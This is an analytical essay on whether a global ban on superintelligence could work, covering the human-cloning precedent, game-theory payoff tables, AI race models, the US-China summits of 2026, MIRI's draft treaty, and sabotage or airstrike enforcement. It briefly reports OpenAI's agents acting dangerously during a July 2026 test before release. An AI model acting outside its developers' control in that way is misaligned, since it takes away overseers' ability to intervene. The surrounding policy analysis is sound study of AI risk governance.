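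### How well has restraint held?

In the first years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a human. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed to have started pregnancies but never reported a birth. The Raëlians, a religious movement, founded a company named Clonaid and ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped it. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. Aguirre warns that national bans on AI have the same weakness, since developers can usually get around them by moving.

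On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, Eve, and by 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 clones. It never allowed independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy. A simple DNA comparison would have shown whether the children were clones, so hardly anyone believes the company.

For most of this period people didn't know how to clone a human, so they weren't really holding back. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported cloned human embryos in 2004, but by the end of 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its research on cloning and succeeded with human embryos only in 2013. In January 2018 a Chinese team announced the first cloned monkeys. About 80 embryos had produced six pregnancies and two live births. The ban has therefore faced a serious test only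 since 2013, or arguably since 2018, rather than since 1997.

A small team of scientists has broken a closely related norm, the one against starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had altered the genes of human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. Most scientists considered this reckless, and many countries forbid it, often in the same laws that forbid cloning. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none raised the alarm in public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, but only after the children had been born. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

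### Why has nobody done it?

Greely calls the absence of human clones "a real mystery". Fear of prison can't be the whole explanation, because so many countries have no law against cloning. BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies* describes a 2007 United Nations University report, which found that about 50 member states outlawed cloning and about 140 did not. The report called cloned babies inevitable, but 19 years later no one has confirmed any. Greely also points out that the laws had hardly changed since the early 2000s, when would-be cloners were holding press conferences, so something else must have made them stop. Still, the law did shut Clonaid's American laboratory, and it probably keeps well-equipped clinics from trying.

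Professional norms matter because cloning takes rare skills. Mitalipov had cloned human embryos and, as far as Greely can tell, never tried to start a pregnancy with one. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* observes that cloning children isn't on any respectable research agenda. The main worry, though, is researchers like He Jiankui, who wanted fame more than he feared his colleagues, and there are surely others.

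Medical danger is a better explanation, at least for the early years. The Center for Genetics and Society's *First monkeys and then us* attributes the fading of the controversy partly to scientists' failure to clone monkeys or apes. Even when a team cloned monkeys in 2018, it needed about 40 embryos for each live birth. Both surviving monkeys came from fetal cells, and the two cloned from adult cells soon died. Anyone who wanted to copy an adult human would have needed dozens of women willing to risk miscarriage or worse. But this deterrent weakens as the methods improve. In 2024 a Chinese team reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years.

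Low demand probably explains most of the restraint since then. Infertile couples can usually turn to IVF or a donor, and a clone would not bring back a dead child. The medical case for cloning embryos also weakened after 2006, when researchers found how to turn skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. That method is simpler than cloning and needs no eggs. Companies can legally clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies, but Greely describes these markets as small. Gene editing, by contrast, could give parents a healthier child, and a scientist broke the norm against it about six years after researchers described the editing tool he used. One breach is weak evidence, but it suggests that a norm lasts longer when few people want what it forbids.

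### Who uses cloning as a precedent?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, said that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies. It listed human cloning first, then changes to genes that children inherit, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. Aguirre likewise counts cloning among the technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast, cites cloning as one reason to think people might deliberately slow AI down.

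A legal paper, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), cites cloning, along with chemical and biological weapons, as evidence that red lines can exist. It also warns that prohibition alone rarely stops a technology from spreading and may push it underground or abroad. Some prominent advocates of banning superintelligence rely on other comparisons. Miotti cites nuclear weapons, and in the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark compared superintelligence with hydrogen bombs and with research on deadlier viruses. These comparisons are closer to what Tegmark fears, because cloning a baby would endanger almost no one except the baby and its mother.

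The response to human reproductive cloning shows that governments as different as those of China, Britain and the United States can condemn a technology before anyone has used it. It is much weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold.

### A clear act, and small stakes

A cloning law can forbid one act that everyone can recognise, placing a cloned embryo in a womb. A doctor either does this or doesn't, nobody does it by accident, and it happens months before a child is born. Even so, lawmakers have argued over definitions. American bills usually name a technique, the transfer of a cell's nucleus into an egg. Canada's 2004 law forbids creating a human clone "by using any technique" and defines the clone by where its chromosomes came from, so it also covers methods not yet invented.

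AI development has no equivalent of implantation, and superintelligence is much harder to define than a clone. Public release could be too late to intervene, because a dangerous system could act before then, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in July 2026. The start of a large training run is a better point to intervene, but companies also start such runs to make ordinary products. Ball argued in the debate that software is very hard to regulate and that governments should look for bottlenecks in the physical world. Cloning has several, including human eggs, fertility clinics and nine months of pregnancy. AI has chips and electricity, but once someone has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

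Far more money is at stake in AI than in human cloning. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, according to Aguirre, while human cloning never had an industry. Tegmark answers that controllable tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, can deliver great benefits without superintelligence. If he is right, these tools could weaken demand for superintelligence, as the new stem cells did for cloned embryos. But those cells did the same job as the embryos with less trouble, and no one has shown that narrower AI could replace a superintelligence so completely.

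Governments gave up no military advantage by banning cloning either. Cloned soldiers, which some people imagined after Dolly, would take 18 years to grow up, and an army can recruit adults now. Ball, by contrast, calls AI a national security priority and thinks the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while other countries do not.

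## Would rival states agree to a ban and keep to it?

In warning about slowing down alone, Ball assumes that other countries would carry on. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when they would. Suppose the United States and China can each build superintelligence or stop.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of competing AI projects, provides the scale for the table, multiplied here by 100. A country gets 100 points for building superintelligence first and keeping control of it, and everyone gets 0 if there is a catastrophe. A country that loses the race to a successful rival gets a score in between, assumed here to be 60. The model has no option to stop, so the table adds one, worth 75 points to each side if neither builds. The table also assumes that both governments put the risk of catastrophe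 at 10 percent, whoever builds. It lists the American score first.

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 75, 75 | 54, 90 |
| **United States builds** | 90, 54 | 72, 72 |

If China stops developing superintelligence, the United States gets a payoff of 90 by building it and 75 by stopping. If China builds it, the United States gets 72 by building and 54 by stopping. The United States does better by building in either case, and the same is true for China. Both therefore build and get 72, although each would get 75 under a ban. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to cheat on a treaty that would benefit both.

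Now suppose that both governments put the risk at 50 percent.

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 75, 75 | 30, 50 |
| **United States builds** | 50, 30 | 40, 40 |

A government that cheated on a ban would now drop from 75 points to 50, so neither side wants to cheat. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A ban is stable as long as each government believes the other is keeping to it. But a race is stable too, because if China builds anyway, the United States does better by competing (40) than by standing aside (30). Two governments that both think superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing extinction could still race to build it because they don't trust each other.

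They wouldn't need much trust to avoid this. With these numbers, the United States should stop if it thinks there is at least a 29 percent chance that China will stop too. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent instead of 50, that threshold would rise to about 74 percent.

### What beliefs make a ban stable?

The temptation to cheat disappears when a world without superintelligence is worth more than the gamble of building it alone. If p is the probability of catastrophe and V the value of a world in which nobody builds, that happens when

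100 × (1 − p) < V

If V is 75, p has to be above 25 percent. A government that is content with the world as it is, and puts V at 95, only has to believe the risk is above 5 percent. A government that thinks it is losing ground to its rival has to believe the risk is much higher.

When fear alone is not enough to keep governments to a ban, inspections can make up some of the difference. Suppose a government that catches the other cheating resumes development in time to compete on equal terms. The cheater then gets only the score for a race. The last column below shows how likely detection must be for cheating to be no better than complying.

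| Risk of catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Neither builds | Kind of game | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 76 | 75 | Both prefer a race to a ban | Even 100% is too low |
| 10% | 90 | 72 | 75 | Prisoner's dilemma | 83% |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 75 | Prisoner's dilemma | 31% |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 75 | Assurance game | None |

The scores are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little. Still, the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and at those levels rival states either don't want a ban or find it hard to keep to one.

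Yudkowsky and Soares accept this logic but reject the estimates. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they grant that a state might gamble on a technology with a 95 percent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that no government would choose that. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has never used them. If the risk is 100 percent, every outcome except a ban is worth 0, so a government loses nothing by stopping, even if it doesn't trust its rival at all.

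North Korea is an awkward example, though, because it did build nuclear weapons, which are useful to it as a threat even if it never fires them. A leader might likewise see superintelligence as something to own and keep under guard. The argument therefore depends on convincing every leader that nobody could guard it. If Washington puts the risk at 5 percent and Beijing puts it at 50 percent, Washington will build regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing's best response is to build too.

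### How racing adds to the danger

So far the risk has been assumed to be the same whether one country builds superintelligence or both do. Armstrong and colleagues show why a race would probably raise it. In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, is how much they mind losing to one another. It runs from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

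Each team adjusts its precautions until no change would help it. If nobody knows how capable any team is, themselves included, they all settle on

s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1

In the model, μ measures how much skill counts towards winning the race relative to cutting corners on safety. When μ is 1 and enmity between the teams is at its highest, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A larger μ makes the race safer because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

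Information changes the result in a less obvious way. The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ at 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Both columns show the least risk when laboratories don't know how capable they or their rivals are, but real laboratories know roughly how capable they are themselves. Sharing that knowledge with each other reduces the risk if enmity is moderate and makes no difference at this value of μ if enmity is at its highest. At higher values of μ and full enmity, sharing slightly increases the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

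If racing raises the risk in the first payoff table from 10 to 40 percent, each side gets 48 from a race but would get 54 by letting its rival build alone and more carefully. This is the game of chicken, in which each government wants the other to give way and may rush ahead to force it to.

In the model, a team that takes full precautions runs no risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows what those precautions are. If they are right, less rivalry would slow the race without making its outcome much safer.

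### Could one country stop first?

The usual objection to an American ban is that China would take the lead. MIRI's drafters think a pause would gain six months, an estimate based on 2025 data collected by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Epoch AI reached a similar figure in early 2026, when it calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a lot", but gave no figure.

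These estimates measure how long China would take to match existing American models. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to reach superintelligence, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes. If Chinese companies advanced from there as fast as American ones would have, an American ban would delay superintelligence by about six months, and China would probably build it. Chinese companies might well be slower without American ones to follow, because they learn from American research and from the outputs of American models, and a ban would cut off much of that.

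Stopping first can make sense in an assurance game, because a visible sacrifice is good evidence that a government is sincere, but it is a mistake in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival's best reply is to build. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning them followed within three years. Soviet cheating on that treaty did limited harm to American security because the United States still had nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up superintelligence might have nothing comparable to protect it.

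The sponsors of the American bill want to combine the two approaches. Their ban would apply at home immediately, while the new department worked with the State Department on international agreements, according to Roll Call. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without such an agreement. As a compromise, Congress could pass a ban that took effect only once China had adopted a similar one. That would protect the American lead, but it would be a weaker signal, because the United States would give up nothing until China acted.

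### Where the governments stand

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China nor Britain has committed to a ban, and nothing the United States and China have announced limits what either may build.

Trump has been the most openly opposed. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also promised to keep racing for the lead, as Datoc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. Since Trump calls all AI "superintelligence", his remark about winning may not refer to machines that outperform all humans. But it describes a contest with a prize for the winner and no shared catastrophe, as a government would if it believed the 5 percent row of the table.

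Xi Jinping visited Washington that same week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who said the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) notes that both leaders had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

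China says AI should remain "always under human control", a phrase Stan (2026) uses as the title of an article on the September talks. Read strictly, this would rule out any superintelligence that people can't control, and nobody yet knows how to control one. But the condition applies to the finished system, so a government could sincerely endorse it while building as fast as possible, if it expected to work out how to control the system along the way. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi also said that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate.

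The two sides did not agree on terminology. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a Chinese spokesperson saying only that China respects the American choice. A treaty would need both governments to mean the same thing by the term.

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The US Treasury secretary,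 Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result, saying both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if it worked, the agreement would cover only how armies use AI and would not restrict its development in laboratories.

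Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has gone further in describing the danger. On 30 November he called AI that builds itself without human control "a dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact", and had been offering Britain as an honest broker since September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

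- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these forbids superintelligence or self-improving AI, and the compact is still only a proposal. A strict version of the first aim could stop a project that nobody knew how to control, much as strict licensing would. Outside experts would also help with a later ban, because governments could learn what the laboratories are doing without relying on the companies' word.

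Public statements are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by persuading the other to be careful. Xi's appeals for human control of AI would look the same whether he feared superintelligence or wanted America to slow down. Sharing the location of China's data centres would be more convincing, because China would have to give up something valuable to do it.

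### MIRI's staged route

The MIRI drafters know that governments won't sign their treaty now. An appendix describes one six-stage path to a full agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The last column compares this scenario with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Stage | What would happen | Nearest equivalent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders jointly rule out some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; governments start tracking chips and researching verification | The understanding on military decisions |
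| 2 | Secure channels between officials; yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data centres; advance notice of large training runs | The agreed channel for AI incidents |
| 3 | Talks on limits to training and research; trials of inspections | None |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | None |
| 5 | Researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | None |
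| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely | None |

Small steps suit an assurance game because each one lets a government show that it keeps its word before much depends on it, which makes the other side more confident that it would also keep to a ban. However, the second stage carries the risk in Armstrong's model, because governments that tell each other what their best systems can do may learn that the race is closer than they thought. It would therefore be safer to report the location of chips first and capabilities later.

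A bigger problem is how long an agreement may take. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, and a treaty with inspectors on each other's missile sites only in 1987, so they took 24 years to get from something like the second stage to the fourth. The MIRI drafters give no dates, but they warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find. Governments could prepare in the meantime by mapping where chips are, funding verification research and not building secret data centres.

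An agreement that reached the fourth stage would still have to survive new leaders, or existing leaders changing their minds. A state that still had its chips could quickly break out, that is, move to build the forbidden system before others could stop it. Closing the chip industry altogether might lengthen the time needed to a decade or more, but the draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Besides the threat of force, the draft suggests several ways to make leaving harder. Countries could keep their main data centres on a third country's territory, or fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments. The United States and China could also install kill switches in each other's clusters. These would remove much of the reward for cheating, but either government could then cripple the other's AI industry in a dispute unrelated to superintelligence.

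## Could military force enforce a ban?

Kill switches and chip locks work only on hardware that inspectors can reach. If a government refuses to join a ban or hides a data centre, other states can impose sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it.

In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence agencies found a country outside an international ban building a large cluster of AI chips, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk came from the other side retaliating. He granted that threatening a country that had not signed the ban would be extraordinary,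 since most arms-control treaties bind only their members.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that private violence would achieve nothing, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would carry on. He defends state force if it is predictable, so that anyone can avoid it by obeying the rule. In his example, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, builds a secret data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China would tell it to shut the site down, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would take the risk. He wants such warnings to be blunt because vague ones have started wars. On one reading of 1939, Hitler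 mistook Britain's polite warnings about Poland for weakness.

### From a complaint to an airstrike

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a procedure for this. A member that suspects another of a violation asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the council can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

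The attacker needs credible evidence, must publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that stays within these limits. The article covers members, countries that never joined and countries that have left.

A single member could attack without asking the council, which reviews the action only afterwards. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block a finding against itself. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has almost the same article, but its larger council could condemn an American or Chinese attack by majority vote. The promise not to retaliate looks fragile under both drafts, because China would have to accept an American missile strike on a Chinese data centre as law enforcement.

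### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, think states might restrain one another without a formal agreement. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance (recounted in Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). If each side can make this threat, neither gains by trying to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect a devastating one in return.

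The sabotage would start with covert damage to training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes. Under the proposal, governments would keep the balance stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up in this situation by default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual threats have the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. MAIM is not a ban, because a project that every rival tolerated could go ahead.

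Many of the criticisms concern the trigger, because AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks proposes to treat thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as the trigger, and expects that stage to last months and be visible from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that a government that waited so long might have no time left to react, and that AI takes over research too gradually to give a rival an obvious day to attack. The plan is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals open their data centres, but a government has to see inside them to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks admits. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for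 Deterrence*, cites the idea as an example of the hype about military AI.

Sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI. A developer that lost 11 percent of its chips would need about 112 days for a 100-day training run. If saboteurs corrupt the run itself, engineers can restore the last good copy of the model. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. To deter a determined government, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and such threats make war more likely.

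The target can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance later to the risk of nuclear war now. The United States could also fortify its data centres and hide its progress. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

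A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that states could agree to keep their computing concentrated and unfortified. The commenter also counted stealing a rival's model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might reassure a government that fears its rival, but if the danger is that nobody can control the model, theft increases it by putting the model in a second country.

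MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at something easier to detect, such as a chip factory or a large concentration of chips. MAIM would then forbid much the same things as a treaty, and inspectors would help make the threat workable.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

A threat deters only if the target believes it. Suppose a foreign project has a probability p of killing everyone, and a strike has a probability s of stopping it for good. The strike also carries a probability r of starting a nuclear war, which is w times as bad as extinction. Attacking is better than waiting if

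p × s > r × w

If the strike has an even chance of working (s = 0.5) and a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction (w = 0.5), s and w cancel out. The government should then attack only if the project is more likely to kill everyone than the strike is to start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain, so he can accept almost any risk of war. The median estimate in one survey of AI researchers was 5 percent, and at that probability a strike with a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war would be a mistake. A rival can do the same calculation, so it would have good reason to dismiss the threat as a bluff. If the strike would only delay the project, s is lower and the case for attacking is weaker.

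Leaders have sometimes taken such risks. President Kennedy blockaded Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962, even though he reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The Soviet Union removed its missiles, but Kennedy had chosen the blockade over the airstrike his generals wanted, and he had secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

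*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, cites the American attack on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement, which has a mixed record overall.

| Attack | What it destroyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Iraq started a secret weapons programme, which ended with the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspections |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | A reactor at al-Kibar, before it ran | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
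| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors; both countries attacked again in February 2026 |

Yudkowsky has argued that without the 1981 raid, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the raid, without a firm plan to build a bomb. The attack led Saddam Hussein to put far more people and money into a covert programme, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

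Israel's raid on Syria is the best case for force, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The programme depended on a single unfinished building and on North Korean help that was hard to replace. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which allowed Assad to act as if there was nothing to avenge.

President Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years, while the head of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

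*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. The United States and China fit this pattern fairly well, having fought each other in Korea. But China has nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel bombed them. Soviet leaders considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after its first nuclear test, but held back. A follow-up study by Fuhrmann and Kreps found that some attacks had delayed a programme, though far from all.

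A data centre is an easier target than a uranium plant inside a mountain because it is large, usually above ground, and cannot run without power and cooling. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a third commercial site was hit in Bahrain.

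Destroying chips could also gain a lot of time. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 116 days at peak speed. If a strike left only 1,000, the run would take 32 years. But the gain disappears if the government can get more chips, or if the run has already finished and someone has copied the model to another site. The attacker therefore has to act early, when the evidence is weakest.

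Force can also damage the inspections that a ban relies on, as it did in Iran. A government that expected an attack would have a strong reason not to declare where its chips are.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter makes two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to keep the peace, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and says that self-defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive.

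Lawyers usually distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack about to happen, from preventive force, used against a danger that may come later. The classic test for pre-emption comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Many lawyers accept some version of this test, but few accept preventive force. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

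The dispute resumed in 2002, when the Bush administration argued that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction required a broader definition of an imminent threat. The next year it invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. A UN panel responded in 2004 that a state with good evidence for preventive military action should present that evidence to the Security Council. A similar mistake could happen under the MIRI draft, which would let one government act on AI-related evidence even if no other government found it credible.

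A training run is not an armed attack, and the people running it may mean no harm. The best legal argument for a military strike anyway is that a threat is imminent once waiting would mean losing the last chance to stop it. Some governments and lawyers already take this view of terrorist plots. If nobody can stop a superintelligence once it exists, the last chance comes before anyone finishes building it. But nobody knows which training run will produce one, so the same argument could justify bombing almost any large data centre.

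Members of a treaty could agree in advance to strikes on their own territory, but the UN Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it, and a government might withdraw its consent just before a strike. Such clauses are also open to abuse. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to take action to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey cited it when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented to strikes at all. A Security Council resolution would solve the legal problem, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto one.

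### Who could be forced to comply?

Yudkowsky's reply to people who find military enforcement shocking is that every law ultimately rests on force. Someone who refuses to pay taxes and then resists arrest will eventually face an armed officer, and he argues that a treaty nobody will enforce isn't a real treaty.

A treaty needs consequences, but in arms control these have seldom been airstrikes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members recommend sanctions and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council. American and Soviet leaders kept to their missile treaties largely because each side knew the other could resume building. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after concluding that Russia had broken it. Responding in kind would work badly for a ban on superintelligence, because it would restart the race the ban was meant to stop. Such a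 ban therefore needs the threat of force more than those treaties did.

The threat of force is much weaker against a great power. After Syria's sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and it struck again with Britain and France after the attack on Douma in 2018. When Britain accused Russia of the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury that year, its allies expelled Russian diplomats and the United States added sanctions. The attacks in Syria killed far more people, but Russia's nuclear arsenal would have ruled out an airstrike even if the death tolls had been similar.

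If the United States and China both wanted a ban, they could probably impose it on most other countries, and controlling the chip supply would achieve much of this before anyone considered bombing. North Korea would be harder, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. Neither superpower could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one cheated, the other's most realistic response would be to resume development, which would hurt the cheater only if the cheater preferred the ban to a race.

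## How much risk of catastrophe would remain under a ban?

Every country bans murder, and people still commit it. A ban that tolerates no attempt to build superintelligence would likewise leave some probability of catastrophe, partly because people may break it and partly because it covers only one source of danger. This residual risk has five main parts:

- Someone builds superintelligence despite the ban, in secret or in the open.
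- AI that the ban permits causes a catastrophe.
- Enforcement goes wrong, for example if a strike on a data centre starts a nuclear war.
- Governments lift the ban, and nobody can control the superintelligence that follows.
- Something the ban doesn't address, such as an engineered pandemic, causes the catastrophe.

Nobody has measured any of these, so the worked figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

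### The chance that someone breaks out

Suppose the chance that someone succeeds in building superintelligence under a ban is h in any one year, and that it stays the same from year to year. The chance that it happens within T years is then

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

| Chance per year (h) | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
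| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |

A breakout might not end in catastrophe, so the next table multiplies the 1 percent row by q, the chance that a superintelligence causes one. For comparison, the risk without a ban is q, assuming that someone would then be certain to build superintelligence.

| q | No ban | Breakout during a 30-year ban | Breakout during a 50-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
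| 10% | 10% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 25% | 38% |

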